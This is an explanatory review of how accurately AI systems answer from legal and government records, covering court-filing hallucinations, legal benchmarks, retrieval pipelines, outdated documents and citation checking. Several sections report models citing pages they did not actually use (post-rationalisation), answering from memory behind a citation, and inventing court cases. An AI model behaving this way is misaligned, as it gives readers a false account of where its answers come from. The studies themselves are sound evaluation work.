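Researchers are trying to estimate how many court filings involve AI. In November 2026, Stanford HAI highlighted research by Ho that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. Such signs aren't proof, as the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* suggests. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises another paper on court filings for relying on a detector whose accuracy test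 included no legal text. Detectors may also wrongly flag people who write in a second language.

The growth from 712 to 2,000 doesn't show that models are getting worse either. More people may be using them, and judges have learned to look for errors. The count also overrepresents invented cases, because they are the easiest legal errors to catch. A search for an invented case's name finds nothing, whereas a filing that misdescribed *Robers* could easily go unnoticed.

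### How well do ordinary chatbots do?

According to Afane and colleagues, most of the incidents in the database seem to come from consumer chatbots rather than lawyers' research tools. Results for the research tools are therefore a poor guide to what most people see. The closest test of a product the public might use is *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It covers ChatGPT Team (a paid version of ChatGPT, with web search) and three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage).

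Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals put the questions to the four products and to lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, while the legal products scored between 78% and 81%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release about Alexi on Business Wire. The legal products scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources.

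The markers gave each answer up to three points, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right. Answers with minor errors or omissions got two points, and answers that were broadly right but had errors serious enough to cast doubt on the whole got one. If 60 out of 100 answers got three points, 20 got two and 20 got one, the score would be 80%, even though 40 answers had errors or omissions. The Stanford researchers could have counted up to 40 of the 100 answers as hallucinated.

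The lawyers lost points partly for being brief. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations. It generally doesn't, with exceptions for those that do business on behalf of their members. The AI products' answers covered the exceptions and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers scored 18% because they left most of this out.

Another question was how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, dated March 2025, was three, with a note that Colorado's rule would end on 1 July. That answer was out of date when Vals collected responses during the first three weeks of July, because only two of the rules were still in force. ChatGPT found the two remaining states but cited an article instead of the statutes. None of the legal products identified Colorado or noticed the repeal.

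The results may make legal AI as a whole look better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, an article on the legal technology industry, notes that all the market leaders are missing. At least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

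Members of the public would probably get worse answers than these, even from the same version of ChatGPT. The questions came from lawyers, and each one included an instruction such as "Search California primary law". A tenant in a dispute with a landlord is unlikely to add one. Even with the instruction, some products answered a question about selling securities through an unlicensed "broker" as if it were about property.

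People without legal training are also more likely to ask questions based on a mistaken idea of the law. The Stanford results are fairly encouraging on this, since GPT-4 hallucinated on only two of the 22 questions with a false premise. But ten of the 22 questions were absurd, such as whether a pedestrian can be charged with stealing sunlight from solar panels. A plausible mistake, such as one about notice periods, would be harder for a model to catch.

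*GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, gave 32 general models 81 practice cases for the German state law examination. The models had no search and had to write a full legal opinion on each case, working out for themselves which laws applied. The reference solutions run to about 7,000 words and cite 52 provisions on average, while the case descriptions cite only four. Three judge models compared each opinion with the reference solution and scored it out of 100.

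Average scores ranged from 4.81 to 76.42. These are marks for whole essays, so they don't measure the share of statements that were true. Human markers also often disagree about such essays. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which the lowest and highest marks for the same law exam answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

In a separate task, the models had to recite provisions of German law word for word from memory. Those that recited more accurately also tended to write better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). Stronger models may be better at both tasks, so the correlation doesn't prove that knowing the text caused the better opinions. Giving seven of the models the statutes cited in the reference solutions raised their scores by only two to six points.

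## How far does supplying the official text keep answers faithful?

Official text can help much more with a simple question about an obscure rule than it did with the German exam cases. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on customs rules from Bangladesh. On questions about a single rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 30% right from memory and 94% when a search system gave it clauses from the official documents. When the answer depended on which amendment was in force, it got only 62% right with the search system.

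### From document to answer

Researchers at Meta AI introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) reviewed 128 studies and found that methods for evaluating RAG systems were still unsettled. The basic design has changed less. For example, a chatbot that answers from a council's own contracts, accounts and by-laws would work in seven steps, each of which can introduce an error.

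1. Software extracts the text from every document. If it loses the heading "£ thousand" above a table, a payment of £900,000 becomes £900.
2. The software cuts the text into passages, since the whole collection is too long to give to the model. A cut can separate a rule from its exception.
3. Another program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in an index. If nobody updates the index after the council amends a contract, the chatbot can't find the amendment.
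4. When a resident asks a question, the system turns it into numbers too and looks for the passages whose numbers are closest. It may miss a contract for "kerbside collection services" if the resident asks about bins.
5. The system ranks the passages it found and keeps the best few. An award notice for £1.2m and an amendment to £1.5m use nearly the same words, so the superseded figure can come first.
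6. It puts those passages into the model's instructions, along with the question. A passage that arrives without its title or date could belong to any contract or year.
7. The model writes the answer. It can misread a passage, leave out a condition or add something it remembers from training.

Dividing a law in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. The first sentence of section 112 of Germany's Civil Code lets a minor run a business independently, and make the contracts it requires, if the minor's legal representative and the family court approve. The second sentence excludes any transaction for which the representative would need the court's approval. In *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026), a method that uses a language model to choose where to divide the text split it between those two sentences. A chatbot that received only the first part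 could tell a 17-year-old shopkeeper that every business contract was allowed.

Errors at different steps add up quickly. Suppose that extraction works for 97% of questions, the search finds the right passage for 90%, and the model reads it correctly for 95%. These are invented rates. If they are independent, the share of questions that get through all three stages is:

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.83

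About 17 questions in 100 fail, although no single stage fails on more than 10 in 100. A perfect search would raise the success rate from about 83% to 92%, while a model that never misread anything would raise it only to 87%. If a question needs two passages and the search has a 90% chance of finding each, the success rate falls to 75%.

Real failures aren't independent. A badly scanned table is harder to extract, find and read, so the same questions may fail at several stages while more of the others pass every stage. A model may also know the answer when the search fails. But 90% may be too high for the search. Prior, Milanova and Schultz tested 21 ways of searching the Civil Code with 525 questions based on ones from laypeople. With the best method, the first ten sections found included on average just 47% of the sections in the answer key. One relevant section may be enough for a useful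 answer, so 47% isn't quite a success rate, but it suggests that matching everyday language to a statute is often the weakest stage.

### How well do models read the right text?

Researchers can test the last step separately by skipping the search and giving a model the right text. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models this way as part of a benchmark for the German public sector. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, split each answer into claims and checked whether each one followed from the supplied text. A faithfulness score of 0.8 means the judge found support for 80% of the claims.

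Large models, with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 0.81, medium models 0.76, and small models, with up to 20 billion, 0.61. The large models all scored between 0.77 and 0.83, but the small ones ranged from 0.20 to 0.81, so an agency that wants to run a small model on its own computers has to test the particular model.

Average faithfulness also varied with the type of text, from 0.76 on both short Wikipedia passages and short extracts from public-administration documents to 0.54 on questions about three German laws. For the legal questions, each model received the full law, about 5,500 words on average.

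The average score of 0.54 doesn't mean that 46% of the claims about those laws were false. The questions and reference answers came from ministries' FAQ pages, and Dalerci and colleagues warn that some of the answers may not be derivable from the law alone. To answer such a question helpfully, a model would have to go beyond the supplied text and lose marks. The judge also marked down correct paraphrases and reasonable inferences, although the models were told to answer the legal questions in a way citizens could understand, which practically requires paraphrasing. Also, 22 of the 39 models were small, which pulls the average down.

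Input length could explain some of the drop. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text into short problems, between the information and the question. With about 30,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space. Across five models and several kinds of task, the drops ranged from 13.9% to 85%.

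The tests used older models on maths, coding and general knowledge, and the effect varied greatly. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost one percentage point on the multiple-choice questions and Claude 3.5 lost 68, while Gemini improved by six points on a set of maths problems. The results are a reason to test a system on long documents, but no single figure for lost accuracy applies to every model.

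In the customs test, every model did better with the full source documents than with about ten clauses chosen by a search, so less text is not always better. The full documents contained more irrelevant material but were less likely to omit a needed provision. GPT-5.2 put amendments in the right order 66% of the time with the full documents and 31% of the time with the clauses.

Newer models can also find the right document and then not use it. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on scientific questions, GPT-5.5 was good at picking out the relevant documents from a noisy selection, but the details in its answers typically came from its training. Claude Opus 4.7 also relied mostly on its training. Both models still beat a more faithful system on the competition's official scores. Remembered details may well be right for a science question, but if a benefit rate changed last month, a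 model that answers this way could give the old rate while linking to the page that lists the new one.

### How much does the official text add?

The fairest way to measure how much the text helps is to ask the same model the same questions with and without it. The customs test does this with 3,050 questions about 644 documents issued between 1969 and 2025. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) does it with 312 questions about six German statutes, where every answer depends on a change in the law.

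One of those questions concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing and signed, so the email would have been invalid. Since 1 January 2025, an email is enough. Other questions are about events before an amendment, for which the current law gives the wrong answer.

The table shows the average score for the customs questions and the share of fully correct legal conclusions for the German ones. The German retrieval system extracted the date from each question and searched only the versions of the law in force on that date.

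| Questions | Model | From memory | Web search | Retrieval | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs rules | GPT-5.2 | 35% | not tested | 57% | 68% |
| Customs rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | not tested | 58% | 64% |
| German law after a recent change | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | not tested |
| German law after a recent change | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | not tested |
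| German law before a change | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | not tested |
| German law before a change | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | not tested |
| German law before a change | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | not tested |

Retrieval raised accuracy by between 13 and 63 percentage points, partly by turning refusals into answers. From memory, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions and got 48 wrong or partly wrong. With retrieval, it answered all of them and got 24 wrong or partly wrong. Halving the number of faulty answers is a big improvement, but a smaller one than the rise in accuracy from 35% to 79% suggests. Some of the refusals may have come from the instructions, which required the model to rely only on supplied legal texts even when there were none.

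Even with retrieval, at least a third of GPT-5.1's answers to the recent-change questions combined the right conclusion with flawed reasoning. It reached the right conclusion on 83% of the questions, but its reasoning was fully correct on only 50%. The text still helped substantially, since none of the model's reasoning was fully correct when it answered from memory.

Web search was much less reliable. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than from memory. On the German questions about past events, models with web search scored 20 to 24 points lower for events before late October 2014 than for more recent ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of the law. Someone with a dispute about an old contract or tax year could easily get today's rule instead of the one that applied at the time.

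Gains are smaller in other subjects. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) reports small and inconsistent improvements on biomedical questions. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 75.7% without retrieval and between 68.6% and 72.3% with it. On 300 questions about AI laws and policies, *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 without search was more accurate than a smaller model with retrieval.

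The gains probably differ because documents help most when the model hasn't already learned their contents in training. Models learn little about council contracts, so the gain for those should be closer to the customs results than to the medical ones, as long as the search finds the right documents.

### When the supplied text is out of date

Retrieval can make an answer worse if it supplies a genuine document that no longer applies. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice, law, software documentation or a platform's policy had changed. They asked models about each case with and without an outdated document, and counted how many correct answers became wrong when the document was added.

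GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, but got 74 of them wrong when given one outdated document per question. In tests of four open models across four subjects, outdated documents also overturned between 17% and 91% of correct answers, and software answers were the most resistant. When given current documents instead, the models followed them in at least 97% of trials.

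Instructing a model to follow the supplied document makes it more likely to give up a correct answer when the document is outdated. Without such an instruction, outdated documents overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GOV.UK Chat and similar assistants have good reason to use these instructions, which are meant to stop the model from relying on its memory. But the model's memory will sometimes be more up to date than the index, so the instructions also remove a possible safeguard.

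A date on the document helps surprisingly little. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 outdated texts and changed only the supposed date of the question, so that the text was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. The models' answers barely changed. When the researchers also gave the date the old text stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

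For a statute, then, "in force until 31 December 2024" is a much better label than "published 3 March 2020". The old text usually doesn't contain the end date, so someone has to know it and add it.

Users can cause the same problem by pasting in an old notice. In one part of the customs test, the question included a confident statement of the wrong version. Even when the system placed official clauses above that statement, no model scored more than about 25%.

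### Which design choices help?

For statutes, the evidence best supports splitting the text at the law's own divisions, such as sections and subsections. In the Civil Code test, searching by subsection or section worked best, and splitting at a fixed word count was among the worst methods. *StrucChunk* (2026) compared the two approaches on the EU's data protection law and a code of criminal procedure. Splitting by structure kept every section whole, while an ordinary splitter couldn't guarantee that for any section. Structural splitting is designed to keep sections whole, so this result doesn't prove that it improves answers.

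A system can also search small passages, then give the model the whole section containing the best match. This keeps a rule and its exceptions together, unless an exception is in another section. The same way of dividing text may not work for other records. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) tested 36 ways of dividing text in six subject areas and found none that was best in all of them. For a table of payments, a natural unit might be a row with its column headings and currency.

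The evidence for adding headings to each passage is mixed. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that adding context from the rest of a document made passage size matter less when searching within that document. But in the Civil Code test, adding a short description written by a language model made the search worse than using plain sections. Headings probably matter more when the model reads a passage than when the search looks for it, because "The limit is £10,000" is useless without the name of the benefit and the year.

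Filtering by the version in force has stronger support. When Prior, Schultz and Grabmair removed the date filter from their German system, accuracy dropped substantially, though they don't give a figure. Replacing the numerical search with a model that picked sections from the statute's table of contents made little difference overall. Similarity search alone can't replace the filter, because two versions of a section may differ by a single number. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal search system should return the text in force on the date asked about, or report that there was none.

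Keeping old versions is more work than deleting them, but it prevents the chatbot from giving the current rule to someone asking about 2019. Where an official consolidated version exists, using it is much safer than storing the original statute and letting the model apply the amendments. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

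The evidence for quoting instead of paraphrasing is less direct. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4o did up to 4% better on a test of long documents when it recited the relevant text before answering. The models they tested also copied text from a long input more reliably than they solved problems with it. A council chatbot could therefore quote the rule first and then explain it. An exact quotation can't change the rule's wording, but it can still leave out an exception.

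Supplying the official text doesn't keep answers faithful if the index is out of date. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Siebenlist and Gnyp propose a system that leaves datasets on the original government portals, and note that it would need regular checks for updates. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard RAG design doesn't record which document version informed an answer, so developers have to add that feature. Without such a record, an agency that discovers an outdated passage can't tell which users received it.

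Simple ways of splitting the text make updates easier. Indexing the whole Civil Code by section took 51 seconds, while the methods that used a language model to choose where to split it took between 9 and nearly 12 hours. A council could rebuild a small index after every change, but the source may still be out of date, as legislation.gov.uk sometimes is.

### How GOV.UK Chat changed

The Government Digital Service made many of these changes to GOV.UK Chat. Before the search, the system filters pages to favour authoritative, up-to-date sources. It cuts pages into sections and keeps the headings above each one. After the search, it adjusts the ranking using weights for different document types, which the team worked out with content specialists. Each passage then goes to the model in a fixed format with the page's description and headings.

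The team says its changes to the instructions and format made answers significantly more accurate and complete, and helped avoid invented links. It doesn't give separate figures for any of the changes.

Favouring current pages suits most people, who want to know today's rule, but it could hurt someone filing a late tax return, who needs the thresholds for an earlier year. The team can't fix such cases one at a time, because the system covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every change has to work across all of them.

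### Which errors remain?

There is fairly good evidence that capable models don't often invent facts when they have the right text. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, gave models the correct passages for 2,989 questions. A large Qwen model invented something in 1% to 4% of its answers, depending on its instructions. This fits the earlier findings that legal research tools only occasionally made up cases and that GPT-4.1 made up no data in the Zurich test.

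But the Qwen figure depends heavily on the scoring. An alternative estimate in the same study put the model's rate at 96%, largely because its long answers contained details that weren't in the few passages used for checking. None of these studies compares the number of inventions by the same model with and without the text. It is plausible that grounding removes most inventions, but nobody has measured the reduction directly for official records.

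Models still misread text that is supplied to them. With the right documents, the best model in the customs test averaged only 68%. Specialists had judged about 95% of the questions and answers to be factually correct, so a faulty answer key can't explain most of the gap. Agents also missed about 40% of the hard Treasury questions when they had the right pages. *GRACE* (2026), which checks each step of a model's reasoning against a supplied text, found that 30.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's steps were unfaithful. Common faults included going beyond what the text said and misreading an argument. A faulty step won't always produce a wrong answer, so the 30.8% isn't an error rate for answers.

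Omissions are the hardest to assess because the usual faithfulness score covers only the claims the model made. Suppose a resident asks what the council has spent and the chatbot replies, "The contract is now worth £1.5m," with a link to the amendment. The amendment supports that one claim, so the answer scores a perfect 1.0, even though it leaves out the £0.9m actually paid. Detecting the omission requires a separate check for completeness, which is one of the Government Digital Service's criteria for GOV.UK Chat.

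## Can a citation be checked, and what does a passed check prove?

A citation lets someone compare an answer with the official record, and software can do part of that comparison before a reader sees the answer. Suppose the council's chatbot replies, "The council has paid £0.9m on contract C-104," and links to the payments table. There are five things to check, roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. The cited record exists. A program looks up the contract number or opens the link, at almost no cost. Official records suit this check because a contract number, statute section or case citation should lead to exactly one record. The check catches an invented court case, but it passes any real record, including one for the wrong contract.
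2. The quoted words or figure appear in the record. A program searches the text, which is also cheap, though it has to recognise "£0.9m", "900,000" and "900" under the heading "£ thousand" as the same amount. It can also match the wrong thing. A program used by Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, matched "1982" inside "1982-83", and in the council's records £0.9m might be the cap on the supplier's liability.
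3. The passage supports the claim. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) suggests asking whether "according to the citation" could accurately go in front of the statement. To automate this, developers use a judge model or an entailment model, a smaller program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Each claim needs its own judgment, which adds cost and delay. GOV.UK Chat already takes 10.7 seconds per answer on average, slower than the Government Digital Service would like. This check misses anything the answer leaves out.
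4. The record is the operative version. If the database stores the dates when each version applied, a program can compare them with the date in the question. The comparison is cheap, but it misses any change that nobody has entered yet, and the program has to guess if the question gives no date.
5. The model drew the answer from the record. A model may remember a figure from its training and then cite a page that happens to contain it. Researchers test for this by changing the page and asking again, which takes at least one extra run and control over the documents the model receives. The result shows how the system tends to behave, but can't prove what happened in an earlier answer.

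### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise how well an answer's citations support its claims. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to calculate both automatically. About a month earlier, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had used human raters to score AI search engines on the same two measures.

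Suppose the council's chatbot gives a longer answer with five claims.

| Claim | Citation | Does the citation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The council awarded the contract at £1.2m. | Award notice | Yes |
| An amendment raised the value to £1.5m. | Amendment | Yes |
| The council has paid £0.9m so far. | Award notice | No |
| A public body must publish a notice before it modifies a contract. | Procurement Act 2023, section 75 | Yes |
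| The council published this notice in time. | None | No citation |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Three of the four citations support their claim, so precision is 75%. (ALCE's own rule for precision is more complicated when a claim has several citations. It tolerates a redundant citation that supports the claim, but penalises one that adds nothing.)

The fourth claim leaves out the exception that small changes to a contract's value often don't require a notice. Neither measure detects the omission if the checker sees only the opening words of section 75, which state the general rule. If the chatbot had added the exception without a citation, the answer would have been better, but recall would have fallen to three out of six, or 50%. Tuning a chatbot to maximise recall could therefore teach it to leave exceptions out.

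A stricter checker might object to the fourth claim. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs one such checker to preserve all conditions, dates and qualifications, and to count a source that supports only part of a claim as partial support. This works only if the passage the checker receives contains the exception.

Gao and colleagues score an answer's content separately from its citations to catch facts that the answer leaves out. They show that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying and citing the first two sentences of the top search result, but its answer would omit much of what the question asked for.

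### How often do citations support the claims?

In ALCE's 2023 tests, ChatGPT's citations fully supported about 74% of its statements on factual questions and 51% on questions that needed longer explanations. Current models are much better at finding real pages, but they still often cite pages that don't support what they wrote.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accountancy firm PwC tested 14 models as research agents that search the web and write cited reports. They used 130 research questions. A program extracted each cited sentence and opened the link, and a judge model checked whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence. The table shows six of the models.

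| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These links almost always lead to a real page about the right subject, but that proves little about whether the page supports the sentence citing it. In more than half of cases, the pages GPT-5.4 cited did not support the sentence.

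That doesn't mean that more than half of GPT-5.4's claims were false, because the judge also failed a claim if the page didn't mention it or if the judge was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so it may have checked some sentences against pages that weren't meant as their sources.

The share of supported claims also fell as the agents searched more. It dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150. A question about one contract shouldn't need many searches, so the results with the limit of 2 are probably the better guide. Even then, about one claim in five was unsupported.

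Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and marking rules, so no single figure describes AI search in general. None of these tests focused on official records.

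The closest evidence on official documents comes from court judgments. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the sources that judges had cited in 50 decisions and gave the reason for each citation. After a filter removed invented citations, people judged that about 80% of the reasons correctly described how the judge had used the source. Checking that a source exists therefore doesn't show that the model has explained it correctly, and the legal research tools likewise cited real cases for the wrong rule.

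### Can software judge support reliably?

Software often agrees with people about whether a source supports a claim, but the rate varies a lot between studies. ALCE's entailment model matched human markers 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judge models agreed with human annotators on between 80% and 95% of claims. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports strong agreement between GPT-4o mini and a majority of three human markers. The lowest figure is from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where researchers and a judge model agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. Agreement rose to 75% after the researchers excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

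Judges can also be consistently too lenient or too strict. In 85% of the disagreements in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers didn't. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of medical claims backed by exact quotations, the judge was stricter whenever it disagreed with either of the two annotators. Each annotator agreed with the judge on about 90% of 70 claims, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. An agency can correct for a known bias when it estimates an overall error rate, but a reader can't use that correction to determine whether a particular answer is sound.

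Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the supported claims and 90% of the unsupported ones. The judge catches 90 of the 100 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 supported ones. Of the 820 claims that pass, only 10 are unsupported, or about 1%, down from 10% before the check. But removing every flagged claim would also remove 90 supported ones, half of all those flagged. A more lenient judge would let more unsupported claims through.

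Using the same checker to choose answers and to score them makes the results look better than they are. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall score. On a sample that people also scored, the automatic recall score rose 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, while the human recall score rose only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%. An agency that uses a judge model to filter answers should therefore have people, or at least a different model, score the results.

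### Citations attached after the fact

A system can write an answer from memory and look for a source afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested this with a program that attached the closest matching passage to each sentence ChatGPT wrote. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as when ChatGPT read the passages first (40.4%). But the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of its statements, compared with 73.6% when it read them first.

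A model that receives the documents first may do something similar without anyone intending it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. This is stricter than the requirement for a faithful answer, which only has to match the record.

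Researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations, on questions that Wikipedia can answer. The model answered a question using five passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different document and asked again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign that the model was matching words rather than using the document's content.

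The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when it was one the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as post-rationalisation of up to 57% of citations, but the figure measures how often the model cited the altered document, not the share of ordinary citations it attached after the fact. They tested one model on one set of questions, and they acknowledge that the evidence is limited.

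Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. The control was especially important for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. When the researchers counted any citation of such a document, the rate was between 79% and 90% with the planted words, compared with 100% in the control. The control rate was 100% because they had chosen documents that the model already cited, so the high rate with the planted words is not evidence that those words caused the citations.

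When the model hadn't cited a document, planting four words led it to do so in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set of web questions. Three agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers were no better. Khan and Bhuyan ran all the tests on free cloud hardware, so cost needn't stop an agency from testing a small open model this way.

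Such a test can't prove where the model got its answer, as one of their examples shows. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from the answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. The citation was clearly unreliable, but the model could still have taken the answer from the article about Ledger, which it received both times.

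Abbas and colleagues tested whether models took their answers from the supplied passages or from memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. A model that gave the original answer instead of the false one had used its memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of these claims still carried a citation.

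The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 8.5% of claims came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. About a quarter of that model's answers in the main test included both dates and a warning that the source looked wrong. This would be useful in a council chatbot because it would alert the resident to a possible error in the record.

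The entailment models that Abbas and colleagues tried were no better than chance at telling which claims came from memory. One of them gave those claims slightly higher support scores on average, although the cited passage never contained the date in the claim. Searching the passage for the date would have caught every such claim from that model.

That search works only when the figure the model has memorized differs from the one in the record. If both are £0.9m, the answer matches the payments table whether or not the model used it. The resident still gets the right answer, so the figure's source hardly matters until the council makes another payment. A model that relies on memory may then keep giving the old total, and comparing its answer with the updated table would expose the error. This check is therefore more useful to the resident than a test of the model's inner workings, and it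 takes much less work.

Both 2026 studies used small models that were no longer new and questions that were not about official records. Answering from memory is probably more of a risk with a famous statute that has recently changed than with an obscure contract.

### Does a citation-enforced tax system work?

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system for tax analysts, the most relevant attempt to build these safeguards for public finance documents. The system splits 298 documents from the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York into 10,491 passages and records the page numbers. It also turns each table row into a sentence that repeats the column headings, so that figures keep their labels.

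If even the best passage matches the question too weakly, the system declines to answer. Otherwise Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, writes an answer from the passages alone, with a document, page and passage reference in every paragraph. A program rejects any answer with a missing or badly formatted reference and has the model try again. If the model keeps failing, the system declines to answer.

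The program checks only the format of the references, so the reported 100% compliance was guaranteed for every answer that passed. Human review assessed whether the passages supported the answers. On 55 questions that Shanivendra wrote, the cited text fully supported the claims in 94.5% of cases, and 1.8% contained unsupported claims. The system also correctly declined to answer 88% of the time when the documents held no answer.

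These results are promising, but they don't establish that enforcing citations made the answers more reliable. Shanivendra writes that the design substantially reduces unsupported claims, but didn't run the same model on the same questions without the enforcement, and compared the design with ordinary retrieval systems only qualitatively. Any improvement could come from the documents, the search or the choice of questions.

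The percentages are also hard to interpret. They match 52 out of 55 and 1 out of 55, which suggests that the total includes questions the system declined. Shanivendra doesn't say how many it declined. If it had declined 20, for example, and all three failures were among the 35 it answered, citations would have supported 91% of the answers, not 94.5%. Even if 52 out of 55 is the right count, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%.

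Reviewers said the system's page references substantially reduced the work of verifying an answer, which matters when a tax booklet runs to dozens of pages.

### Do readers open the sources?

People rarely open the sources behind AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data that 900 US adults shared for March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

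People might search differently when they want a quick fact, which could explain some of the gap. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They controlled for the type of search and for differences between users, and the gap remained. The data still can't prove that the summaries caused it.

The 1% figure may also be slightly low, because the researchers could detect clicks only on the first three sources in each summary. On phones, some summaries showed no sources until the user tapped to see more. The searches covered all topics, and someone about to claim a benefit has more reason to check a source than someone looking up a film. But the rate would have to be many times higher for most readers of official answers to be checking them.

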